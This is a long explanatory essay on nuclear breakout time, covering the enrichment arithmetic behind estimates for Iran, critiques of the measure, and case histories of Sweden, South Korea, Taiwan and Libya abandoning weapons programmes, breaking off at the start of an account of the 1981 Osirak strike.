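# Breakout time and the value of delaying nuclear proliferation without stopping it

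## What breakout time is and how it is calculated

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, nearly every such state has promised not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. But the treaty allows its members to run a civilian nuclear industry, and some of the plants that make reactor fuel can also make the material for a bomb. A government that fears another state's nuclear programme can therefore seldom make a bomb impossible, but it can try to delay one. Governments have tried to do this through pressure, agreements, sabotage and bombing.

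Efforts to delay proliferation are usually measured by breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, starting from its present plants and stocks. The term became common during the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), it was a key measure by which members of the US Congress judged that deal. Breakout time covers only the production of the material, and much of the confusion about it comes from mistaking it for a forecast of when a state will have a bomb.

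### The material, and why it gets the attention

States make bombs from highly enriched uranium or from plutonium. Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that only the lighter one, uranium-235, can sustain a chain reaction by itself, and that it makes up just 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share to about 5 percent in fuel for most power reactors and to around 90 percent or more in weapons-grade uranium.

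The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to sort them by their tiny difference in mass. The common method today is the gas centrifuge, a tube that spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outward. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers link hundreds or thousands into cascades, in which each machine passes slightly richer gas to the next. Samore (2022), in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?*, points out that the same centrifuges can make both fuel and bomb material, and that the main difference is how the operator arranges the cascades.

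In a reactor, some of the heavier uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can then separate from the spent fuel. A state taking this route needs both facilities, and Holdren regards reprocessing as more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment.

The IAEA uses a rule of thumb for both materials called the significant quantity, which is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. This is roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive, allowing for material lost in production. Some analysts think a capable state could make one with less, so they estimate shorter breakout times.

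Breakout time covers only the production of fissile material, although a bomb needs a good deal of work after that. One reason is that producing the material is the hardest technical step for most countries, according to Samore, and a state that starts from nothing needs years to build the plants. Production is also easier to monitor, because inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium. The later work needs no such plant, and the Arms Control Association notes that a state could hide it more easily and that outsiders would struggle to quantify its progress.

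Published guesses about how long that later work would take Iran bear this out, and they vary too widely to base a negotiating position on. Holdren cites estimates of a month to a year. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) gives 6 to 18 months. Samore cites an Israeli intelligence officer who thought it could take up to two years. Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014) reports that the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told senators in 2010 that it would take three or four years, including the time needed to fit the weapon to a missile.

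Producing the fissile material is the slow step only for a state without large stocks, though. By November 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Iranian Nuclear Crisis*, Iran could have produced enough for a bomb in under seven days. Production was then the quick step, and the only remaining reason to measure it was that it was visible.

### Breakout time is not postponement

Time to a weapon is breakout time plus the time needed to turn the material into a working bomb. Journalists and politicians often call breakout time the time to a weapon, which makes a bomb sound closer than it is.

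Both figures concern a dash at plants that inspectors know about. Sneak-out is the making of bomb material in secret plants, and a breakout estimate for declared plants does not cover it. (Samore adds a further route, "creep out", in which a state expands its declared plants gradually and in full view, so that no single step provokes a strong reaction.)

A state has nuclear latency when it has the skills and facilities to make a bomb but does not have one. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, treats latency as a spectrum, from a uranium mine and a research reactor at one end to large enrichment plants and suitable missiles at the other. Latency does not imply intent, and many countries have some but show no sign of planning to use it. When a state builds latency to keep the option of a bomb open, specialists call this hedging.

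Postponement is the number of years by which a measure delays a state from getting a bomb. It is easy to confuse with a longer breakout time, but a measure can produce either one without the other.

A state could build an enrichment plant just large enough to fuel one big power reactor, put it under safeguards and run it for forty years without ever wanting a bomb. Analysts measure the capacity of such plants in separative work units (SWU), the standard unit of enrichment work. By Holdren's figures, this plant would do about 146,000 SWU a year. A significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,400 SWU, as the calculation below shows, so the state's breakout time would be about two weeks throughout the forty years. If a treaty obliged the state to shut half the plant, its breakout time would double to four weeks, but the postponement would be zero because the state was never going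 to build a bomb.

A second state might have no declared enrichment plant but be fitting out a secret one. If saboteurs wreck its machines and it gets its bomb three years later than it otherwise would have, no published breakout estimate will have changed.

Iran in the early 2010s resembled the first state in that its nominal breakout time had been under six months for four years without any dash to a bomb, as Crisis Group observed in March 2015. The calculation estimates how long a dash would take, but not whether a state will attempt one.

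### The calculation

An enrichment plant takes in feed and puts out two streams: the product, which is richer in uranium-235, and the leftovers, which engineers call tails. Write $F$, $P$ and $W$ for the masses of uranium in feed, product and tails, and $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_W$ for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so, as MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) sets out, two balances must hold, one for all the uranium and one for the uranium-235:

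$$F = P + W \qquad\qquad F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$$

Together they give the feed that each kilogram of product requires:

$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W}$$

The work of sorting depends on the same quantities:

$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

$V$, the "value function", is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material approaches purity in either isotope. $S$ is the value of the material that comes out minus the value of the material that went in. It is measured in kilograms of separative work, and one kilogram is one SWU.

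The calculation for one significant quantity from natural uranium assumes a product that is 90 percent uranium-235, so 25 kg of the isotope is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium. The feed is 0.711 percent uranium-235 and the tails are 0.3 percent, a typical choice.

- Feed per kilogram of product is (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218. The plant needs some 6,060 kg of natural uranium and leaves about 6,035 kg of tails.
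- The value function comes to 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed.
- The work is 27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,060 × 4.869, which (before rounding) is about 5,360 SWU, or 193 for each kilogram of product.

Breakout time is the enrichment work needed for one bomb divided by the rate at which the centrifuges can do it. The 2015 deal left Iran with 5,060 working first-generation IR-1 centrifuges. The AEI Critical Threats Project (2012) put the demonstrated output of each IR-1 at roughly 0.9 SWU a year. Together, they can do about 4,550 SWU a year, so enriching enough uranium for one bomb would take 14 months.

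Small changes in the inputs change the result by months. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, gave the IR-1's output as 0.75 to 1 SWU a year in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*; over that range, the same calculation gives breakout times from 17 months down to just under 13. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives exactly a year for the same 5,060 machines. It uses a lower output per centrifuge, 0.79 SWU a year, but also assumes less material per bomb, which lowers the enrichment work required to 4,000 SWU. The two differences nearly cancel. Matching breakout times are therefore weak evidence that two estimates rest on the same assumptions.

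### What existing stocks do to the answer

The calculations so far start from natural uranium, but a state that already holds partly enriched uranium has done more of the work than the percentages suggest. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are the heavier isotope. To reach 20 percent, a plant has to remove about 965 of the heavy atoms. To get from 20 to 90 percent, it has to remove only about 27 more. According to the Arms Control Association, enriching to 20 percent takes about nine tenths of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Holdren puts the share at 71 percent for reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent, and 97 percent for uranium enriched to 60 percent.

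The Washington Institute published figures from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, showing the work needed per kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium for three kinds of feed. The table applies those figures to one significant quantity and to the same 5,060 centrifuges at 0.9 SWU a year each. Garwin's examples assume tails of 0.4 percent, which means the plant extracts less of the uranium-235 in its feed. It therefore uses more natural uranium but does less work, so the first row shows less work than the calculation above.

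| Feed | SWU per kg of product | Uranium feed needed | Total SWU | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 170 | 8,000 kg | 4,730 | 12.5 months |
| Low-enriched (3.67%) | 63 | 760 kg | 1,760 | 4.6 months |
| Near 20% (19.75%) | 18 | 130 kg | 490 | 1.3 months |

The table's figures are idealized. They leave out the time needed to rearrange cascades, and they assume that no centrifuge breaks and that the state has enough of the relevant feed material. A state with less has to make up the difference from less enriched material. The table still shows why negotiators care as much about uranium stocks as about running centrifuges. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department adviser on nonproliferation, wrote in Brookings' *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (2014) that many combinations of centrifuges and stocks yield the same breakout time, so a deal can allow more of one in exchange for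 less of the other.

### Long enough for what?

A breakout time is long or short only in relation to what other governments would do with it. They have to notice the dash, agree on what it is and what to do about it, and then do it before the state has its material:

$$T_{\text{breakout}} > T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{respond}}$$

Kahl's *Inflection Point* defines a "breakout capability" as the ability to produce the material for a bomb so quickly or so secretly that others could not detect it and respond in time. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an older IAEA planning rule based on similar reasoning, under which the time to detect a diversion should roughly match the time a state would need to convert the diverted material into bomb components.

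Heinonen estimated the right-hand side. If Iran did not hide a violation, he reckoned, inspectors would find it within two weeks at worst, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran did try to hide it, laboratory analysis of environmental samples would take at least two months, and a confirming round would take at least another month. He calculated that this left three or four months for everything else under the prospective deal. He thought this was extremely short, since a dispute over what counted as a breach could alone take many months.

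The inequality also shows that faster detection can increase the margin, just as a longer breakout time can. NTI's *Eric Brewer on the Iranian Nuclear Program's Entry Into Dangerous New Territory* records that Brewer called for daily visits to Iran's enrichment sites when the country's breakout time had become shorter than the interval in which inspectors could count on noticing a breakout attempt.

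How much time a government needs depends on how it plans to respond. Einhorn expected diplomacy to come first, with meetings of the IAEA board and the Security Council followed by new sanctions. These steps could take many months, and using force would look legitimate only if they had failed. Air strikes are much quicker. Crisis Group argued that the United States could launch them within days, so there was little practical difference between breakout times of 6, 12 and 24 months. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a hawkish critique of the Iran talks, also questioned the value of a longer breakout time. It argued that diplomatic pressure was unlikely to change the mind of a regime already racing for a bomb, and suggested that the certainty of a prompt attack might deter it better than the prospect of a year's deliberation.

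Both are right that a government set on bombing needs only weeks. But a government that has only weeks must either bomb or acquiesce, and it must decide on early and possibly ambiguous evidence. Extra months give it time to be sure and to try something else first. Einhorn's argument did not require anyone to use those months. He wanted the leaders of a state seeking a weapon to believe, before they started, that they would not finish in time, and he conceded that no particular breakout time guarantees this. A shorter one would be enough if detection were quick and the threat credible.

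### What the measure misses

Critics from opposite camps make much the same technical complaints. The first is that the estimates are worst cases. Crisis Group objected that they usually ignore the breakdowns that had plagued Iran's programme for a decade. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that publishes the best-known estimates, gave a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months for Iran in its *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* of early 2020. Estimators do not deny that they assume the worst case, and the Institute describes the figure in its *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* of 2022 as a "credible, worst-case" estimate.

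The Institute's estimate of zero assumed that Iran held 43.1 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That stock contains just over 25 kg of uranium-235, which exceeds a significant quantity without further enrichment. In the same summer, Samore put the breakout time at a few weeks. He assumed that Iran would go on to enrich the uranium to 90 percent. He also appears to have read the 43 kg as the weight of the gas, about a third of which is fluorine, so in his account the stock fell a third short of a bomb's worth. Much of the gap between the estimates came from different definitions of breakout time and different readings of the 43 kg figure, but the public debate treated them as rival judgements of the danger.

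Planning around a worst case is sensible if acting too late would do serious harm. But a worst case is a poor forecast, and using it as one causes problems.

Critics also object that breakout time counts the material for only one bomb. Samore, a former adviser to President Obama on weapons of mass destruction, told the news agency IPS, in an interview carried by Common Dreams, that a dash for one bomb's worth was "an implausible scenario". The state would expel inspectors and invite attack, and would end up with one untested device or only the material for one. FPRI's critic distinguished this "nominal" breakout time from an "effective" one, the time needed to make enough material to be reasonably sure of a usable weapon, or at least two or three bombs' worth. Material for later bombs can take longer to produce because the first uses up the most highly enriched material. For Iran in 2022,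 Samore estimated a few weeks for the first bomb's worth and a few months for the second.

FPRI's critic concluded from this that Iran was further from a bomb than the US administration implied and that there was still time to press it harder. Crisis Group instead concluded that Congress should stop fixating on the number.

A more serious objection is that capacity is weak evidence of intent. Between mid-2019 and mid-2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about twelve months to between three and six, but the Arms Control Association saw no sign that Iran's leaders were closer to deciding to build a bomb. It thought they were putting pressure on the other parties to the deal. It also worried that a published countdown makes the last day before a significant quantity look like a deadline for military action, which might persuade the state that it needs a bomb.

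Breakout calculations also leave out secret plants, which is the most serious omission if the aim is to predict how a country would actually get a bomb. Nobody can calculate the output of an unknown number of centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* reports that US intelligence agencies judged Iran more likely to use undeclared plants than declared ones if it decided to build a bomb. Heinonen listed earlier surprises, including the Soviet centrifuge programme, Syria's reactor and North Korea's enrichment plant.

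Defenders of the measure concede nearly all of this. In Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, an official who helped draft the US government's 2013 fact sheet on the Iran talks called the one-bomb scenario an over-simplification but used it anyway, because it is quantitative and lets people compare different sets of limits. Samore thought the concept unrealistic but called it "a political fact of life" and expected it to be the test of any deal.

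A better defence of breakout time than convenience starts from Einhorn's view, in Brookings' *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, that nobody could take away Iran's knowledge of how to build and run centrifuges, so the realistic aim was to deter its use. On that view, a dash at inspected plants looks foolish partly because it would take long enough for others to see it and stop it. It might look less foolish if the breakout time were a few days and inspectors came once a month. The evidence for this is not strong, since Iran's breakout time did fall to days and Iran still did not dash. But Brewer's account of 2023 to 2025 suggests that fear of attack had a lot to do with that restraint, and the detect-and-respond logic relies on that fear.

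Declared plants can also supply a secret one. Heinonen described a mixed route, in which a state makes low-enriched uranium openly and then takes it to a small hidden plant for the last stage of enrichment. Because most of the enrichment work is already done by then, the hidden plant can be much smaller than one that starts from natural uranium. A cap on declared stocks slows this route too, but the published breakout time does not measure that delay.

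## Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan: weapons programmes abandoned during a delay

A delay is most valuable if the state gives up its weapons programme before the delay ends. Specialists use the term "nuclear reversal" for a state's decision to give up a weapons programme, or the option of one, that it had pursued. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all did this during the Cold War, after delays of between five and twelve years, though the delay contributed more in some cases than in others.

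### Sweden, 1945–1968

No outside power imposed the delay in Sweden. Jonter (2019) recounts in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* that, within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, military leaders asked the new National Defence Research Agency for a report on atomic weapons. From 1949 the agency shared the work with AB Atomenergi, a state-controlled company. The agency did the weapons research, and the company was to build a reprocessing plant and heavy-water reactors. Such reactors run on natural uranium and can make weapons-grade plutonium. Because they were also part of the civilian power programme, the government could prepare for a bomb without deciding to build one. By 1955 the agency thought Sweden could build a bomb if it had the plutonium, and its scientists designed a programme to make 100 tactical weapons.

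Sweden's commander-in-chief called publicly for nuclear weapons in 1954. The Conservatives agreed, but the governing Social Democrats split. In February 1956 the prime minister, Tage Erlander, who at first favoured the bomb, persuaded his party's board to put off its decision until 1958. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about production and that a Swedish bomb would complicate the disarmament talks between the superpowers. Waiting also suited both factions, because opponents could campaign while supporters continued the technical preparations. In 1958 parliament postponed the decision again and funded only "protection research", officially meant to help Sweden withstand a nuclear attack. A party committee concluded in 1959 that the decision could wait until at least the mid-1960s. Meanwhile the agency studied weapon design under cover of protection research.

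Sweden put off deciding whether to build nuclear weapons while it shortened the time it would need to build them. According to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010), by 1968 Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years. It still lacked a reprocessing plant, a supply of heavy water and aircraft adapted to carry the bombs.

Support for the bomb fell sharply over the same period. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes wanted one and 36 percent did not; by 1965 the figures were 17 and 69 percent. The Social Democrats' women's federation led the opposition, and churches, unions and peace groups joined it. The armed services also lost enthusiasm because of concerns about their budgets. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, and the air force worried that a bomb would take money from its new fighter.

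American policy also pushed Sweden towards giving up its weapons programme. In the late 1950s the United States cut the price of enriched uranium, which made light-water reactors cheaper to run than Sweden's heavy-water design. Weapons-grade material is harder to get from a light-water reactor, and buyers of American fuel had to promise not to use it for weapons. Sweden also came to depend on American missile technology. A 1960 US National Security Council paper stated that the United States would be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack. Jonter finds no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government, but its military commanders seem to have concluded that the American nuclear umbrella covered Sweden anyway. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968.

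The delay gave the campaigners, the cheap fuel and the supposed nuclear umbrella time to change minds, and a decision forced in 1957 might have gone the other way. Jonter finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's skilful management, and much of that management was putting the question off. But the delay was partly a symptom of weak demand for a bomb. Erlander himself began to have doubts in 1957, and a government that badly wanted a bomb would hardly have kept postponing the decision.

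### South Korea, 1974–1982

President Park Chung-hee had a stronger motive, because he feared that the United States would abandon his country to North Korea. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 US troops in South Korea, and a few years later Park began a secret weapons effort, Project 890. *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part I* (Burr, 2017) describes a late 1974 report to Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, that Park had told Korean journalists he wanted bombs by 1977. The report's own estimate was 1980, if South Korea violated safeguards. A few months later, US intelligence agencies judged that the country could have both a bomb and missiles to carry it within ten years.

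Park's government turned to France for a means of producing plutonium, and France agreed to sell it a small reprocessing plant. South Korea's ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to make weapons material. The deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, replied that it could separate 20 kg of plutonium, or two and a half significant quantities, in a year of uninterrupted running. The ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

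The plant gave the United States something specific to block. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memorandum by Lodal and Elliott of Kissinger's staff, included a draft instruction for the embassy in Seoul to warn the South Koreans that the plant could jeopardise American nuclear assistance, particularly a pending loan for their second US-built power reactor. Canada, which was also selling South Korea a reactor, made the sale conditional on ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea ratified it in the spring of 1975, though Jang finds that American pressure mattered less than historians commonly assume. Ratification put the country's nuclear plants under inspection, so Park could not have finished a bomb openly without renouncing the treaty.

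Park's ministers still refused to cancel the French contract. They objected that Japan was buying a much larger plant from the same suppliers. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), the American ambassador replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border with the North. One American memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, referred to "an element of bluff" in the refusal and recommended keeping up the pressure.

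Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, argue that the matter was settled largely in Paris. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with French missiles, but his atomic energy commission wanted the sale, and breaking the contract would have lost him support at home. He asked President Ford to make South Korea cancel instead, and meanwhile withheld approval for the work to begin. The South Koreans eventually concluded that the plant would never come and gave up the deal in January 1976, though according to Yoon (2008) they officially only postponed the purchase indefinitely. They signed the contract for the Canadian reactor the same month.

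Park suspended Project 890 in December 1976. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) draws on a 1978 CIA report to explain why. American officials had told his ministers that the programme endangered the alliance, and had threatened to cut off support for South Korea's nuclear power industry. The United States had also given him reason to trust the alliance more. After North Korean soldiers killed two Americans on the border in August 1976, it sent an armada and daily flights of B-52 bombers, which was more than Park had expected. The CIA also thought that the warhead team "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence", and that Park saw no immediate need for a bomb.

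South Korea had only suspended its programme, and the suspension soon came under strain. In January 1977 President Carter ordered a plan for withdrawing American nuclear weapons from the country, and he also intended to withdraw ground troops. By May, South Korean officials and newspapers were openly discussing a bomb, and in September the missile engineers resumed work. In June 1978 the CIA found no sign of weapon design or of any attempt to acquire reprocessing, but it did find that permitted research on explosives and missiles was moving the country part of the way towards a later programme. Carter reversed his troop withdrawal in 1979, and Park was assassinated that October. General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in 1980 and badly wanted recognition from the Reagan administration, scrapped what was left of the programme. Hayes and Moon date this to 1981, and Han (2020), in *South Korea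 and Nuclear Weapons*, to 1982.

The delay and the abandonment are hard to separate here because the same American threats helped to produce both. But the loss of the French plant probably mattered in its own right. When Carter's plans revived South Korean interest in a bomb, the country had no source of plutonium and would have had to build a reprocessing plant itself, because no supplier would sell it one. The worst doubts about the alliance came in the five or six years between the cancelled contract and Chun's decision, and the president who had wanted the bomb died during that time.

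### Taiwan, 1976–1988

Of the three cases, Taiwan's best shows what a delay can do, because its government tried again after the first one. In the late 1960s it bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model India used to make the plutonium for its 1974 test. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) cites a 1972 US intelligence estimate that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but that Taiwan was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978. Like South Korea, Taiwan lacked a way to separate the plutonium.

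American officials confronted Taiwan three years in a row. In September 1976 the government of Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to give up all reprocessing. A few months later an inspector found that someone could have removed spent fuel unseen through an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover. The United States then demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium and stop any work leading to weapons-usable material. Chiang agreed, and Taiwan closed a laboratory that could have separated small quantities of plutonium and shut the reactor down, restarting it in 1978 on American terms. That summer an American team suspected a secret enrichment programme. Chiang made a new promise and complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

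Taiwan's reasons for wanting a bomb grew stronger in 1979, when the United States moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing and gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute in 1985 to become able to produce weapons within three to six months of a decision. He chose that period because the military believed it could hold out no longer against a Chinese attack, whereas outsiders usually compare a state's time to a weapon with the time they would need to stop it.

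Taiwan began building a secret plant to separate plutonium. Chang Hsien-yi, the nuclear institute's deputy director, was passing information to the United States, apparently because he feared that the programme would start a war with China. The CIA took him and his family out of the country in January 1988, ABC17 News reports. Chiang, by then president, died the same month. The Reagan administration had feared that Hau would use the succession to seize power and order a bomb. It pressed the new president, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme, and he did. Taiwan shut the reactor for good and filled the separation plant with concrete. Most of the dismantling took less than a year.

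According to an assessment quoted by Global Security Review, Taiwan in January 1988 was at least a year or two away from the capability that Hau had ordered, which was not a large margin. If Taiwan had worked without interruption from 1976, then by the time Chiang died it might well have been able to make a bomb within months, and Lee would have had much more to give up.

The 1977 limits probably account for some of that margin. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* states that the limits "proved essential" when Taiwan tried again, while a later account by the institute says they failed on a technical level to stop the secret work. The two assessments are compatible. Scientists continued computer simulations and explosives tests, but according to Burr they had still not separated any plutonium by 1988, and American experts had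 spent a decade visiting their laboratories.

The Institute credits American leverage with ending Taiwan's weapons programme. Taiwan relied on the United States for reactor fuel and for goods that its defence and civilian industries needed, and defiance would have left it alone against China. Reassurance cannot explain why Taiwan gave up, since its security guarantee was weaker by then than in 1976. The delay kept Taiwan from getting a bomb until an informant and a change of president gave the United States an opportunity to act, but it did not create American leverage or weaken the generals' wish for a bomb.

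### Libya

Libya's reversal also lasted, but it is harder to present as a success. Muammar Gaddafi had bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, and in December 2003 he agreed to give everything up. Sanctions had isolated Libya for years, the United States had just invaded Iraq, and in October Western governments had intercepted a shipload of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. Analysts still dispute which of these mattered most. Much of the delay before 2003 was due to Libya's own difficulties, as it had bought far more equipment than it could use.

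In March 2011 Western aircraft intervened in Libya's civil war, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's 2003 disarmament deal as a trick to disarm the country before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for having shipped his nuclear equipment to the West. Libya was nowhere near a bomb in 2003, so it is far from clear that keeping the programme would have saved him. But a government weighing a similar offer now has to consider what its new partners will do once it has disarmed. The Libyan precedent may therefore have led governments to demand more in return for giving up their programmes.

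### How many states stopped, and whether they wanted the bomb

*Delaying Doomsday* (Mehta, 2020) estimates that roughly three times as many states have given up nuclear weapons, or the pursuit of them, as have kept an arsenal. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so the ratio implies somewhat under thirty reversals. An earlier article, *Never Say Never Again* (Levite, 2003), also finds a surprisingly large number of reversals. It attributes the slow spread of nuclear weapons mainly to a political climate, created by the United States, that discouraged governments from seeking them.

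Any count of states that gave up weapons programmes depends on what qualifies as starting one. Sweden is on the usual lists although its government never decided to build a bomb. Levite explains the behaviour of many such states as hedging. If most of the states counted were hedging, "giving up" often meant only letting an option lapse. Levite (2019) warns that good research on reversal needs high-quality primary evidence, which governments have strong reasons to hide. Park Chung-hee's own papers may not survive.

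Mehta gives outside powers a larger role, arguing that they can persuade states to stop by combining rewards and threats. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of her book, *Delaying Doomsday*, summarizes her advice as making weapons harder to acquire and easier to surrender. South Korea fits this explanation well. The United States blocked the French plant and threatened to withhold a loan, but it also reaffirmed its security guarantee and discussed further nuclear assistance. Choi and Lee report that some historians think Park's government was ready to stop well before January 1976 and was holding out for better terms.

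If they are right, South Korea illustrates a selection problem that affects this whole literature. The states that gave up may have been the ones that wanted the bomb least. If so, their record is a poor guide to how a state that wants it badly will behave, and Mehta's ratio does not mean that a delayed state has a three-in-four chance of stopping. Sweden looks like a case of weak demand. Park's case is mixed, since the CIA thought that in 1974 he had authorised only the capacity to build bombs, as a precaution.

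Weak demand for nuclear weapons cannot fully explain why South Korea abandoned its programme, and it is a poor explanation for Taiwan, judging by what each did when the pressure eased or its fears returned. South Korea resumed missile work within a year of suspending it, once Carter had announced the withdrawal of US ground troops. Taiwan went furthest, with a secret separation plant less than a decade after promising to give up reprocessing. Sweden, by contrast, let its option go even though it was only a few years from a weapon.

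South Korea and Taiwan both depended on the United States for their defence, their reactor fuel and much of their trade. This dependence is also a selection effect, and probably a more important one than weak demand. Burr points out that the United States could send inspection teams into Taiwan but lacked the power to change the direction of India's or Pakistan's programme in the same years. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose work Choi and Lee summarise, similarly argues that states dependent on world trade have more to lose from a bomb than closed economies such as North Korea's. According to the publisher's summary of Mehta's *Delaying doomsday* (2020), American inducements can convince "even the most committed of proliferators". These three cases do not support a claim that strong, because the most determined of them, Taiwan, was also among the states least able to refuse.

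### How firm the reversals are now

Taiwan's reversal looks likely to last. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever rebuild the programme, since the reactor has closed and most of the staff have gone, and estimates that a new programme would take several years. Hunter, in *The changing global politics of nuclear weapons*, sees no sign that Taiwan will change course. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, which formally gave it the protection its generals had assumed it had in 1960.

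South Korea's non-nuclear status is less settled. Hunter describes its public debate as increasingly open to acquiring nuclear weapons, and opinion polls have found majorities in favour for years. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that the country might build its own if the threat from North Korea worsened. Three months later he reaffirmed the country's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States gave South Korea a larger say in planning for the use of American nuclear weapons. The exchange resembled the bargain of the 1970s, with a public hint of a bomb followed by a stronger American guarantee. In November 2025 the two governments announced American support for a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, although the Ford administration had worked hard to prevent reprocessing there.

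The technical obstacle has also shrunk. In 1974 American analysts thought South Korea needed about six years to produce a bomb. By 2017, South Korean sources cited by Burr suggested it would need six to nine months to produce a testable device. Mattiacci and Jones, whose statistical model allows states to move away from a bomb as well as towards one, find that latency makes states more likely both to pursue a bomb and to acquire one. South Korea gave up its weapons programme but later built one of the world's larger nuclear industries, and its restraint now depends much more on the alliance and its own choice than on any lack of means.

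## The 1981 Israeli strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor

The United States could delay the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear weapons programmes because both countries depended on it. Israel had no such leverage over Iraq, and on 7 June 1981 it bombed the French-built reactor from which it expected Iraq to get plutonium. This was a preventive strike, meant to stop a future shift in power rather than an imminent attack. It lasted less than two minutes and Israel suffered no casualties. Politicians have cited it ever since as proof that bombing can stop a state from getting nuclear weapons. Historians are much less sure, and several argue that the strike turned Iraq's vague ambition into a serious weapons programme.

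### The reactor and the raid

Iraq began negotiating with France for a reactor in late 1974. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), Iraq wanted a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France would not supply one and agreed in 1975 to sell a research reactor of its own Osiris type, with a small companion reactor. The French called the main reactor Osirak, and the Iraqis called it Tammuz 1. Its fuel was uranium enriched to 93 percent, which contains so little uranium-238 that it yields practically no plutonium. To make plutonium, Iraq would have had to irradiate natural uranium in the reactor and then separate the plutonium from it. Italy was supplying laboratories that could have helped with the separation.

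The fuel itself could be used in a bomb, but France had delivered only about 12 kg of it, less than half a significant quantity. According to the National Security Archive's *CIA and U.S. diplomats warned in 1979-1980 that Israel might attack* (2021), France had also taken "preventive measures" without the Iraqis' knowledge. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq’s Osirak 1981* (2021), a reprint of the archive's introduction to the declassified documents, gives the example of irradiating the fuel, which makes it dangerous to handle and hard to turn into a weapon. It is unclear whether France told Israel about these measures.

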